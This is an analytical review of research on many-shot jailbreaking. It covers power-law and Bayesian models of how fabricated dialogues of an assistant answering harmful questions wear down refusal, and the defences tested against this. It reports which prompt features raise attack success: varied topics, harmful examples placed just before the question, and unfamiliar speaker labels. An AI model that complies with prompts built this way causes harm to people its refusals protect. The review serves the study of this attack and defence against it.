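Prompts that show an assistant answering harmful questions can also weaken refusal, though encyclopedia passages and web pages don't usually contain such demonstrations. The effect grows with the number of demonstrations in a pattern that fits an equation. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) measured it over hundreds of demonstrations. Earlier researchers had used only a few, partly because a typical model could read only about 4,000 tokens at once. The largest limit rose to 10 million tokens during 2023.

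### From five demonstrations to 256

Each test prompt contained an invented conversation in which an assistant answered harmful questions, followed by a new question for the model. The researchers used up to 256 demonstrations and ran most of the tests on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time. They used a classifier to identify refusals, and it matched the human labels on about 98% of 2,000 responses. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses to four kinds of request.

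| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Anil and colleagues summarise their results on Claude 2.0 as no effect with five demonstrations and a consistent effect with 256. Five demonstrations did not get Claude to comply with harmful requests, but milder misbehaviour took fewer demonstrations than compliance did. When the demonstrations showed an assistant insulting people who had asked harmless questions, about eight were enough for Claude to insult the user more than half the time, and 256 raised the rate to more than 90%.

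"Consistent" slightly overstates the results for the harmful requests. At 205 demonstrations, between 27% and 61% of Claude's responses were not harmful, depending on the category. But the rates of harmful responses were still rising, even in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B also showed similar trends. The researchers compared them on yes-or-no questions about psychopathic traits, and with enough demonstrations all of them gave the psychopathic answer almost every time. This is weaker evidence than the table, because copying a pattern of one-word answers does not give anyone harmful help.

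Some members of the team repeated the Claude 2.0 test separately, with their own code and 200 requests from HarmBench. With 128 demonstrations, 31% of the attempts succeeded. The best other attack that HarmBench's developers had tried on Claude 2.0 succeeded 2% of the time.

### Negative log-likelihood and the fitted law

Success rates are uninformative when an attack almost always fails. If a model refuses 200 out of 200 requests, its chance of complying could be one in a thousand or one in a billion. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured how likely the model was to give a particular harmful response, whether or not it ever gave that response.

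A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response gives P, the probability of that exact response. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is −log P, using the natural logarithm. It is 0 for a response that is certain, 0.69 for one with 50% probability, and 4.6 for one with 1% probability. If the NLL of a harmful response falls, that response is becoming more likely.

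The researchers took harmful responses written in advance, calculated their NLL after *n* demonstrations, and averaged over many questions. The averages followed a power law:

−E[log P] = C n^(−a) + K

E stands for the average, and C, a and K are constants fitted to the data. C sets the starting level, and the exponent a sets how fast the NLL falls as the number of demonstrations grows. K is the NLL that remains however many demonstrations the prompt contains. If K is 0, enough demonstrations make the harmful response almost certain.

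In an example with invented numbers, a single response has K = 0, C = 10 and a = 0.5. With one demonstration, the NLL is 10, so the probability of the response is e^(−10), or about 0.005%. With 16 demonstrations, the NLL is 10/4 = 2.5 and the probability is 8%. With 256, the NLL is 10/16 = 0.625 and the probability is 54%. The table compares this case with one where C is doubled and one where a is halved.

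| Constants | Probability at 1 demonstration | At 16 | At 256 | Demonstrations needed for 54% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 10, a = 0.5 | 0.005% | 8% | 54% | 256 |
| C = 20, a = 0.5 | under 0.001% | 0.7% | 29% | 1,024 |
| C = 10, a = 0.25 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 8% | 65,536 |

Doubling C quadruples the number of demonstrations needed, from 256 to 1,024, while halving a raises it to 65,536. But both changes give the same probability at 16 demonstrations, so a test that stopped there could not show which change had occurred.

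The first row also shows how a smooth law can look like a threshold. The NLL falls steadily, but the probability is negligible for the first few demonstrations and then rises quickly, much as Claude 2.0's harmful response rates did.

The NLL translates directly into the chance of a harmful answer for a yes-or-no question, but not for a long answer, because P is the probability of one exact wording. The average NLL for the harmful requests was in the hundreds, so the model had practically no chance of producing those exact words. Yet with 64 demonstrations Claude gave harmful responses to 14% to 37% of the requests, because many other wordings also count as harmful. The law describes how fast harmful text becomes more likely, but researchers still have to sample responses to learn how often a model complies.

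### What training changed

If K is 0, plotting NLL against the number of demonstrations on logarithmic scales gives a straight line. Its slope is −a, and its height at one demonstration is log C, which Anil and colleagues call the intercept. They used the slope and intercept to examine how training protects a model.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept and left the exponent roughly unchanged. The researchers write in one caption that training decreased the intercept and in the main text that it increased it, but the fitted quantity C went up. Training therefore made the harmful response less likely (higher NLL), but each further demonstration still made it more likely at about the same rate.

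This is like moving from the first row of the illustrative table to the second. The model looks much safer on short prompts, and an attacker needs a longer prompt to get the same result. Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough for a product that limits prompt length. But they also found that combining demonstrations with another type of attack could lower the intercept again and cancel some of the protection.

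Adjusting the model's temperature, a setting that makes its probabilities more or less even, reversed only a small part of the rise in NLL during reinforcement learning, even at the best setting. If training had only made the model more confident in its preferred responses, raising the NLL of everything else, this adjustment should have reversed most of the rise.

Training aimed directly at the attack gave much the same result. The researchers fine-tuned a model to give harmless responses after up to ten demonstrations, some of them harmful, and then tested it with up to 30. C rose again, and the exponent hardly changed. After enough of this training, demonstrations of harmless answers no longer made a harmless answer more likely, presumably because the model had already learned to give one, but harmful demonstrations still made a harmful answer more likely. Reinforcement learning on prompts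 with up to ten demonstrations also left the exponent for harmful responses unchanged.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. Panickssery had also worked on the original study. The two researchers found the same power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples that mixed refusals after harmful demonstrations with ordinary conversations.

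The slope is the change in the logarithm of the average NLL per token each time the number of demonstrations doubles. On the insult test, it went from −0.013 before training to 0.001 after. It was also flat or slightly positive on two sets of harmful questions from sources not used in training. On the remaining set, which came from the same source as the training questions, demonstrations still had some effect, with a slope of −0.011.

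The length of the training prompts may explain much of the disagreement. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30, so their model had to generalize to longer prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 demonstrations for harmful questions and 65 for insults, and tested on no more than 48. Their model may have learned to resist prompts of familiar lengths without learning to resist much longer ones.

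Their projection leaves this possibility open. For the set where the slope stayed negative, they estimate that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at around 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They treat this as out of reach because they give the model's context limit as 8,192 tokens. But in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so 256 demonstrations would fit.

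Either a smaller exponent or a larger K could explain the flatter line, and a straight-line fit can't distinguish them. Either change would be a real improvement, and Anil and colleagues name both as goals for a lasting defence. Their own training had not noticeably changed K.

### Model size, topic and format

Anil and colleagues fitted the power law to models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning. The larger models had larger exponents, so they learned faster from the demonstrations and tended to need fewer of them to reach a given probability of a harmful response.

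The relationship between size and exponent may depend on the task. In an appendix, the researchers fitted a more detailed formula to an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters:

NLL = C₁ (1 + n/n₀)^(−a₁) + C₂ (1 + N/N₀)^(−a₂)

Here *n* is the number of demonstrations and *N* the number of parameters. The first term describes learning from the prompt and the second the advantage of a larger model. Because the exponent a₁ does not depend on *N*, a larger model starts from a better position but learns from demonstrations at the same rate. The formula fitted a test of truthful answers and a set of school mathematics problems. It did not fit the questions about psychopathic traits, so it can't replace the simpler law for harmful behaviour.

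Adding 1 inside the bracket also keeps the value finite at zero demonstrations. In the original law, n^(−a) is infinite there, although Anil and colleagues describe the law's intercept as the model's behaviour with no demonstrations.

Covering a variety of topics in the demonstrations mattered more than closely matching the topic of the final request. When the final request concerned deception, demonstrations drawn from all the other harmful categories worked about as well as demonstrations of deception, but demonstrations of discrimination alone did not work. For most of the other categories, leaving out the matching topic reduced the effect, but harmful responses still increased with the number of demonstrations.

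In tests on Llama and Qwen models, however, Kim and colleagues found that demonstrations on many topics did no better overall than demonstrations on a single topic. They took their examples from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training write new ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that the new examples may have been more effective because they were unfamiliar to the models.

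Anil and colleagues swapped the labels that mark the user's and assistant's turns, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes substantially altered the power law's starting point, C, but had little effect on its exponent. If anything, the unusual labels made the harmful responses more likely, possibly because safety training had not covered them. So a model can learn from the demonstrations even when they are not in its usual conversation format.

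### The same law on harmless tasks

Demonstrations improve performance on ordinary tasks in a similar way. When Anil and colleagues gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 examples from six harmless tests of logic, common sense and general knowledge, the NLL of the correct answers also followed power laws. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, describes the attack as a special case of in-context learning.

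If so, a developer can't easily remove the model's ability to learn from harmful examples without damaging its ability to learn from useful ones. The shared pattern supports this view but doesn't prove it, because different processes can produce similar curves.

The researchers also worked out one way a power law could arise. If part of a network averages a signal from each demonstration, the average tends to get closer to its long-run value as demonstrations are added. Errors above and below that value cancel out in the expected result, except for an effect that depends on their squared size. This effect shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so the expected probability of success approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1. The researchers left it to later work to test whether real models do this.

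### Measurements since 2024

Many-shot prompts still worked on later Claude models. In its 2025 system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reports that Opus 4 complied with about 25% of requests for harmful advice on an evaluation taken from the original study. The earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 3 complied at almost the same rate, which suggests little progress on this problem between those releases. Anthropic adds that its protections against the most serious misuse include safeguards separate from the model.

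The 25% rate does not show whether the old exponent still holds. Anthropic gives only one rate, without the number of demonstrations, and many combinations of C and a could produce it. The rate is also not comparable with the 39% to 73% for Claude 2.0, because the prompt lengths and the requests may have differed.

Kim and colleagues question whether the number of demonstrations is the right measure. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 clearly harmful requests and measured how often the attack succeeded. When the models were instructed to behave harmfully, the success rate peaked early, usually at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then declined, and rose again near the maximum length. When instructed to behave safely, the models mostly resisted until the prompts became very long.

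A power law with positive constants can't produce a decline, since every added demonstration should make the harmful response more likely. But Kim and colleagues measured success rates instead of NLL. They note that models often perform worse on long inputs. A very long prompt might therefore also lead to confused answers, which a judge could mark as failed attacks.

They also tried to separate the effect of the number of demonstrations from that of prompt length, since the two had increased together in the original study. They built three sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 harmful demonstrations, with each set filling about 128,000 tokens. Success followed prompt length more closely than the number of demonstrations, and it rose sharply near the maximum length in all three sets.

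One weakness of the comparison is that the demonstrations had to differ in length, averaging about 1,000 tokens each in the smallest set and 64 in the largest. One long, detailed answer may influence a model more than a short one, so fewer demonstrations could have the same effect without length itself being the cause. Still, the result is a reason not to treat *n* in the power law as purely a count of examples.

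*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve, instead of a power law, to the success rate in models that accept images as well as text. The curve's inputs include the number of harmful demonstrations, their share of all demonstrations and the number of harmful categories they cover. It accurately predicted success for combinations of these inputs that were left out of the fitting.

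An S-shaped success rate can be consistent with a power law in NLL. In the illustrative case, the probability also follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. To tell the two laws apart, researchers would need to fit both to the same responses and compare their predictions at lengths left out of the fit. A related 2026 study, *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, mixes harmless demonstrations with harmful ones.

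The general pattern holds in at least one newer model, but the old exponents are not a reliable guide to current ones. They were measured on models that developers have long since replaced, and Ackerman and Panickssery's results suggest that suitable training can change the slope. A useful update would report NLL and success rates for current models at several prompt lengths, including lengths well beyond those used in their safety training.

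### Documents are not demonstrations

The power law alone does not predict the effect of adding documents to a prompt, because an ordinary retrieved document counts as zero demonstrations, however long it is.

The results with documents also follow a different pattern. Five passages made Llama-3-8B clearly less safe in An and colleagues' tests, while eight demonstrations barely changed Claude 2.0's rate of harmful responses. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but it gives no reason to expect a document to behave like a weak demonstration.

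Demonstrations and web pages differ more clearly in whether they need to match the subject of the request. A varied set of demonstrations on other topics could make Claude answer deceptive requests. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, only web pages on the subject of the request raised the average harm score. Demonstrations seem to show how an assistant should respond, which can carry over between topics.

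The distinction is less clear when the document is a record of conversations, such as a chat log that a moderator wants summarised. If the log shows an assistant complying with harmful requests, it effectively contains demonstrations. The formatting experiments suggest that unfamiliar speaker labels would not stop a model from learning from them. But the prompts in those experiments ended with a new harmful question, while the moderator's prompt ends with a request for a summary, and the power law was not fitted to prompts like the moderator's.

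## Why examples shift behaviour

The power law describes how fast demonstrations change a model's behaviour but doesn't explain why. One explanation is that a language model acts as if it were working out what kind of text it is continuing. A transcript in which an assistant has answered fifty harmful questions probably continues with a fifty-first answer. A model that predicts text well should therefore predict that answer, even if it would predict a refusal when the same question stands alone.

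### Prior odds and evidence

Suppose a prompt could belong to one of two kinds of text. In kind C the assistant complies with harmful requests, and in kind R it refuses them. Bayes' rule gives the probability of C after a set of examples D:

P(C | D) = P(D | C) × P(C) / P(D)

The same rule holds for R. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(D), the overall probability of seeing those examples:

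P(C | D) / P(R | D) = [P(C) / P(R)] × [P(D | C) / P(D | R)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds of C after the examples. The first bracket is the prior odds, before any examples. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better C predicts the examples than R does. If the examples are independent once the kind of text is fixed, this ratio is a product with one factor for each example. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

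log posterior odds = log prior odds + evidence from example 1 + evidence from example 2 + …

If the prior odds of C to R are 1 to 10,000 and each example is ten times as likely in C as in R, two examples bring the odds to 1 to 100, four make them even, and six make them 100 to 1. As with the power law, a steady build-up of evidence can look like a sudden change in behaviour.

This account can also explain a result from Claude 2.0, where the effect of demonstrations on many topics carried over to deceptive requests, but the effect of demonstrations of discrimination alone did not. A varied set is evidence of an assistant that answers anything, while a narrow set fits an assistant with only one failing almost as well as it fits one that answers anything.

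A 2022 paper by Xie and colleagues made the idea prominent. They showed that an ideal predictor trained on sequences from several simple random processes learns from examples by implicit Bayesian inference. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof depends on specific assumptions about the data and doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

### A scaling law with priors in it

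Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the account into a formula that can compete with the power law. For two groups of tasks it is

p(n) = [ρ₊ P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊ P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ P₋^(Kn)]

Here p(n) is the probability, after n examples, of a response that fits them. The priors for the task in the examples and for the alternatives are ρ₊ and ρ₋, and P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of a typical example under each. K is an efficiency coefficient that lets an example count for more or less than one full update.

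The formula is an average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by the posterior probabilities. With P₊ = 0.9, P₋ = 0.09, K = 1 and the same prior odds of 1 to 10,000, four examples make the weights equal, so p is about 0.5. With K = 0.5, it takes eight examples to make the weights equal.

It is useful for safety research because its parameters have separate meanings. Training could lower the prior on harmful behaviour, so that the behaviour takes more examples to appear. It could lower P₊, so that the model does the harmful task badly even when the examples leave no doubt about the task. Or it could lower K, so that the model learns less from each example.

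Arora and colleagues first trained small models from scratch on artificial sequences from five random processes, so they knew the true priors. They fitted each law to the whole learning curve, and separately to only the first 5% of its points to see how well it predicted the rest. The errors below are relative to the average probability. The bounded power law is the version that stays finite with no examples, and the logistic law is an S-curve in the logarithm of n.

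| Law | Error on the whole curve | Error predicting from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, main version | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |
| Power | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bounded power | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |

The Bayesian law described whole curves no better than the other laws, but it was best at predicting the rest of a curve from its early part. That advantage comes partly from how the law was simplified, not just from Bayes' rule. With five tasks, the full law has 31 parameters. The main version reduces them to 16 by using a single probability, for each task, for examples from all the other tasks. Sharing the parameters in a different way raises the prediction error to 0.0603, barely better than the power law, and not sharing them raises it to 0.1820, the worst result of all.

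The fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should be, since the five processes were equally common in the training data. K also rose with example length, which makes sense if longer examples carry more information.

The team then fine-tuned the small models on only one process, as a stand-in for safety training. Modest fine-tuning shifted the prior sharply towards that process and left the models' knowledge of the others mostly intact. Larger models needed more fine-tuning to shift the prior. Preference training, which rewards one response over another, disturbed more of what the models knew, and every law fitted worse as this training continued.

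On seven Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the average error was 0.1628 for the Bayesian law and 0.1675 for the power law. Most differences between laws were not statistically significant.

The most relevant result for refusal comes from Arora and colleagues, who compared the base Llama 3.1 8B model with its instruction- and safety-trained version. The trained version had a lower prior on harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the posterior still reached its maximum. They conclude that training did not remove the model's ability to pick up the behaviour from examples. This agrees with the finding that ordinary training raises the intercept of the power law but does not change its exponent.

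This evidence comes from one pair of models, though. The trained version generally learned better from examples than the base model, except on the HarmBench requests, so training may have affected more than the prior. The flatter slopes in Ackerman and Panickssery also suggest that training aimed at many-shot prompts can do more than ordinary training did here.

### Predicting the turning point

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, work with the log odds directly:

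log posterior odds = b + g N^(1−a)

N is the number of examples, b is the log prior odds and g is a positive constant. If the nth example adds evidence proportional to n^(−a), the total grows roughly as N^(1−a). For an ideal Bayesian learner with independent examples, a would be 0 and each example would add the same amount. Bigelow and colleagues assume slower growth because earlier studies had found power laws.

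Writing L for the log posterior odds, the probability of the behaviour in the examples is 1 / (1 + e^(−L)). This gives an S-shaped curve, which crosses 50% when L is 0, at

N* = (−b / g)^(1 / (1−a))

For example, if the prior odds are 1 to 10,000, b is −9.21. If the evidence from N examples is 2√N, the turning point comes when 2√N = 9.21, at about 21 examples. If safety training squares the prior odds, to 1 to 100 million, the evidence has to reach 18.42, and the turning point moves to about 85 examples.

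| Examples | Probability, prior odds 1 to 10,000 | Probability, prior odds 1 to 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5% | under 0.001% |
| 16 | 23% | 0.003% |
| 25 | 69% | 0.02% |
| 36 | 94% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 8% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 83% |

Squaring the prior odds quadruples the turning point because the evidence grows slowly as examples are added. If every example added the same amount of evidence, the turning point would only double. Lowering the prior therefore gives more protection in a model that learns less from each new example than from the one before.

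Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 examples. They used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. Three sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two covered forms of nihilism. They also steered the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, represented in the formula as a constant shift in the log odds. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities on held-out data averaged 0.98. The correlation was about the same for two other small models and for Llama-3.1-70B, which took on the personas after only a few examples.

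The 0.98 is a very close fit, but "held-out" here refers to strengths of steering left out of the fitting. The formula was still fitted to results for prompts of every length, so the score doesn't show that someone could measure a model on ten examples and predict what it will do after a hundred, which is what a safety tester would most want to know. Yes-or-no answers are also weak evidence about whether a model will help with harmful requests, and the formula describes averages over many prompts, not the response to any single one.

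The derivation also contains a tension, because the formula takes its exponent from the power law but doesn't reproduce that law. Past the S-curve's turning point, the negative log-likelihood falls much faster than any power law. In the illustrative case, it is about 0.00002 at 100 examples, while a power law of 1/√n gives 0.1.

### Induction heads and copying

Bayes' rule doesn't specify how a network would carry out the calculation. The best-known candidate mechanism is the induction head, a type of attention head. Attention heads are components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has introduced "Tessa Orlov" and "Tessa" appears again, the head makes "Orlov" more likely. Induction heads depend on a head in an earlier layer that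 records, for each token, which token came before it.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) recounts the main evidence from small models with one to three layers. Scores on this measure improved when induction heads appeared during training and got worse when the researchers removed them. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analysed a minimal version of an in-context learning task and found that just three dimensions of the model's parameter space account for the appearance of an induction head.

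Anil and colleagues derived a power law from a simplified model that builds on this account. In the model, a single attention head collects information from n examples and passes it to the final question. The head splits its attention between the examples and a marker at the start of the text. The marker's share is c / (n + c), where c is a constant. With c = 4, the marker receives half the attention when there are four examples and a tenth when there are 36.

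If the examples are exact repetitions, the head's output differs from its limit only because of the marker's share. This gap shrinks as 1/n, so the exponent is 1.

When the examples in a prompt vary, each one combines the common task with something of its own. In the list "banana: yellow, grass: green, blood: red", every item names a colour, but only one contains the word "red". The individual parts average out in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, which gives an exponent of 1/2. This is the limit for a single prompt, but averaging over many prompts can bring the exponent back to 1.

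Arora and colleagues' objection that this can't be the real mechanism seems too strong. They argue that the simplified model predicts a pure power law, whereas the laws that level off at both ends fit real models better. But most of the differences in fit were not significant, and c / (n + c) does level off when n is 0. It becomes a pure power law only when Anil and colleagues simplify it for large n.

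More seriously, literal copying can't produce some of the behaviour. In Bigelow and colleagues' personality questions, the persona's answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half. A head that copied earlier answers would be right about half the time, but the models came close to 100%. They must have picked up something more abstract, closer to "answer as this person would". *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compares induction heads with another proposed mechanism, function-vector heads, which pass on a compact representation of the task.

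The circuit account is compatible with the Bayesian one. Heads that average a task signal over many examples could compute something like a posterior, but nobody has yet shown that they do this in the many-shot experiments.

### Why a good fit is not proof

Arora and colleagues call the Bayesian reading compatible with how models behave but do not claim to have proved it, because laws with no Bayesian basis fitted equally well. Another reason for caution is that Bigelow and colleagues made each further example add less evidence in their formula in order to match the data. This might be justified, for example because similar examples overlap, and *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* subtracts a term for that overlap.

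A better test is whether the model behaves as every Bayesian learner must. If the order of the data carries no information, shuffling the data should not change the prediction. The prediction also should not change, on average, when the model generates more data for itself. Suppose a model has seen 50 coin tosses and gives heads a 60% chance on the next one. If it then makes up 20 more tosses and predicts again, its average prediction over many such runs should still be 60%, because it has learned nothing new.

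In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 meet this requirement, called the martingale property, on simple artificial data. The property held when the models generated only a little data, but their predictions drifted over longer runs. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

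Their result and the close fits can both be right. Anil and colleagues shuffled their demonstrations, and Bigelow and colleagues averaged over 100 random sequences per condition. Averages like these can follow a Bayesian curve even if the order of the examples affects the model's output in each prompt.

One recent result suggests that an example's position matters a good deal for refusal. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that a single safe example at the end of a many-shot prompt greatly reduces the attack's success. If every example had equal weight, one safe example would be unlikely to offset a hundred harmful ones. The paper's preferred explanation is that harmful examples act like temporary fine-tuning and push the model's internal state away from refusal. But a Bayesian could reply that a refusal is unusually strong evidence, so the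 result doesn't settle which explanation is right.

Newer models can apply Bayes' rule when they have room to work it out. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to update explicit probabilities, for instance about which invented class a protein belonged to as laboratory results came in. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, and did far better when they could reason and run code. But calculating a probability on request is different from being swayed by examples, so the study doesn't show that a model that drifts into harmful answers has made any such calculation.

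### Documents and instructions as evidence

Even a document that contains no demonstrations could in principle make compliance more likely, if it appeared more often in text where the assistant answers than in text where it refuses. A grounding instruction seems likely to have this effect, because in training data "answer from the documents below" presumably comes before an answer far more often than before a refusal on grounds of harm.

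No study has tested this extension on refusal. Known results can be restated in its terms, but restating them doesn't explain them. In An and colleagues' tests, for example, documents and the instruction to use them multiplied the odds of an unsafe answer by about 34 for Llama-3-8B and by about three for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A Bayesian account can fit both figures by giving each model its own likelihoods, but it could have fit the opposite result just as easily.

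An explanation based on only two kinds of text also doesn't account well for irrelevant documents, which came with the same instruction but did not raise harm on average. The model can comply, refuse or report that the answer is missing, so the explanation would need odds for all three, and a document's relevance would mainly affect the third.

Experiments on harmless tasks suggest a way to measure the effect of an instruction. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) treat a description of a task as a prior and count how many examples it can replace. In one of their calculations, a precise and fully reliable description replaces about 106 examples. If there is a 10% chance that it describes the wrong task, it replaces fewer than five until some examples confirm it. A single sentence can therefore in theory replace many demonstrations, which removes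 one objection to the claim that a short grounding instruction could matter.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained small networks on descriptions that were right 90% of the time. The networks kept treating descriptions as about 90% reliable even when every test description was right. By analogy, a model trained on grounding instructions that appeared almost only in harmless tasks might keep treating them as a sign that a task is harmless. This is speculation, since the study used regression and number-guessing tasks.

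Models do not necessarily treat an instruction as a fixed rule. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) gave a model new meanings for words, then a sentence that supported or contradicted those meanings. The model's predictions depended on how the sentence fitted the new meanings.

A direct test for refusal would measure the log odds of compliance with different numbers of harmful demonstrations, then repeat the measurements with a grounding instruction, with relevant documents, and with both. If the instruction and documents act as a prior or as independent evidence, each should shift the log odds by the same amount regardless of the number of demonstrations. A shift that grew or vanished as demonstrations were added would count against this explanation.

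## Whether harmless text and harmless examples erode refusal

Each demonstration in a many-shot jailbreak shows an assistant complying with a harmful request. Ordinary document work also involves doing what the user asks, but the requests are harmless. If complying with harmless requests is enough to weaken refusal, models have something like a general instruction-following mode, and helpful work on harmless material should make them more likely to comply with a harmful request that comes next.

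One older result suggests that this can happen. In Fu, Li and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 was more willing to perform a strictly guarded task after performing a weakly guarded one, whether or not the text in the first task was harmful. Dai and Patel (2026) tested the idea on newer models in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*

### Mixing harmless and harmful demonstrations

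Dai and Patel gave four open models conversations with up to 128 earlier exchanges. In some exchanges the assistant answered a harmful request, and in the others it answered an ordinary request from a public chat dataset. Each conversation ended with one of 1,404 harmful questions from three test sets, and the researchers asked each question twice, with different earlier exchanges. A classifier labeled each response as a refusal or as compliance, which included any response that wasn't a refusal, even a vague or useless one.

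They compared three hypotheses. Let b be the number of harmless demonstrations, h the number of harmful ones, and P the probability that the model complies with the final question.

- Total count, P = f(b + h): the model learns only that the assistant complies, so the two kinds of demonstration are interchangeable.
- Harmful count, P = f(h): harmless demonstrations have no effect, because the model already answers harmless requests.
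- Joint count, P = f(b, h): both kinds matter, but differently. Harmless demonstrations can increase harmful compliance (amplification) or reduce it (dilution).

The total-count hypothesis describes a general compliance mode in its purest form. A weaker version of the mode would appear as amplification.

Dai and Patel tested the total-count hypothesis, which predicts that the share of harmful demonstrations makes no difference when the total number is fixed. They used six totals from 4 to 128 and varied the harmful share from none to all. The share made a clear difference at every total for Llama-3.1-8B, Allen AI's OLMo-3.1-32B and Google's Gemma-4-31B, which generally complied more as the harmful share grew. Demonstrations of either kind had little effect on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and the share had a statistically significant effect on it at only four of the six totals.

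The trends were the same when the harmless requests sounded dangerous and when they were rewrites of the harmful requests that kept their sentence structure. The models were therefore responding to the harmfulness of the requests, not just to their topic or style. With the rewrites, however, the share had no significant effect on GPT-OSS at any total, so the case against the total-count hypothesis is weaker for that model.

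### What the coefficients mean

Dai and Patel then held the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of harmless ones, and fitted a logistic regression:

log [P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁ log(h + 1) + β₂ log(b + 1)

The left side is the log odds of compliance. The coefficient β₂ is zero if harmless demonstrations don't matter, positive if they amplify and negative if they dilute. With natural logarithms, going from 0 to 31 harmless demonstrations multiplies the odds by 32^β₂, which is given in the last column of the table.

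| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | β₂ | Effect of 31 harmless demonstrations on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | × 1.12 |

If Llama complied with 50% of the harmful questions, 31 harmless demonstrations would lower that to about 35%. The effect on GPT-OSS is statistically significant (p = 0.011) but tiny, and would raise compliance from 10.3% to 11.4%.

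These coefficients describe harmless demonstrations that appear alongside harmful ones. With 16 harmful demonstrations and 48 harmless ones, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no demonstrations. If the harmless examples had only diluted the influence of the harmful ones, compliance should not have fallen below its rate with no demonstrations.

Harmless examples seem to have strengthened Llama's refusal in their own right. Dai and Patel suggest that they reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. In the Bayesian account, they would then be evidence for the kind of text in which the assistant refuses. Gemma stayed well above its starting rate with the same mixture, so dilution of the harmful examples is enough to explain its result.

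### Order and copied format

The order of the demonstrations affected compliance for every model except GPT-OSS. With 32 of each kind, compliance was highest when the harmful demonstrations came last, just before the final question. It was about 35 percentage points higher for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo than when they came first. Putting them in the middle gave almost the same result as putting them first, so the increase depended on having harmful demonstrations close to the question.

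This fits poorly with the idea of a general mode, because models that had just finished harmless work complied less than models that had done the same amount earlier. It also suggests that the regression understates how much harmless examples protect Llama and Gemma, because the harmless demonstrations in those tests always came first, furthest from the question.

In another experiment, Dai and Patel separated compliance from imitation by starting every demonstration response with the same words, either a neutral label or a phrase agreeing to help, and checking whether the model copied them. Llama put the neutral label on 86.9% of its refusals, so it had learned the format from the examples but still declined the requests. Gemma used the phrase agreeing to help in 52.1% of its compliant responses but in only 0.1% of its refusals, which suggests that its refusals override the format set by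 the examples.

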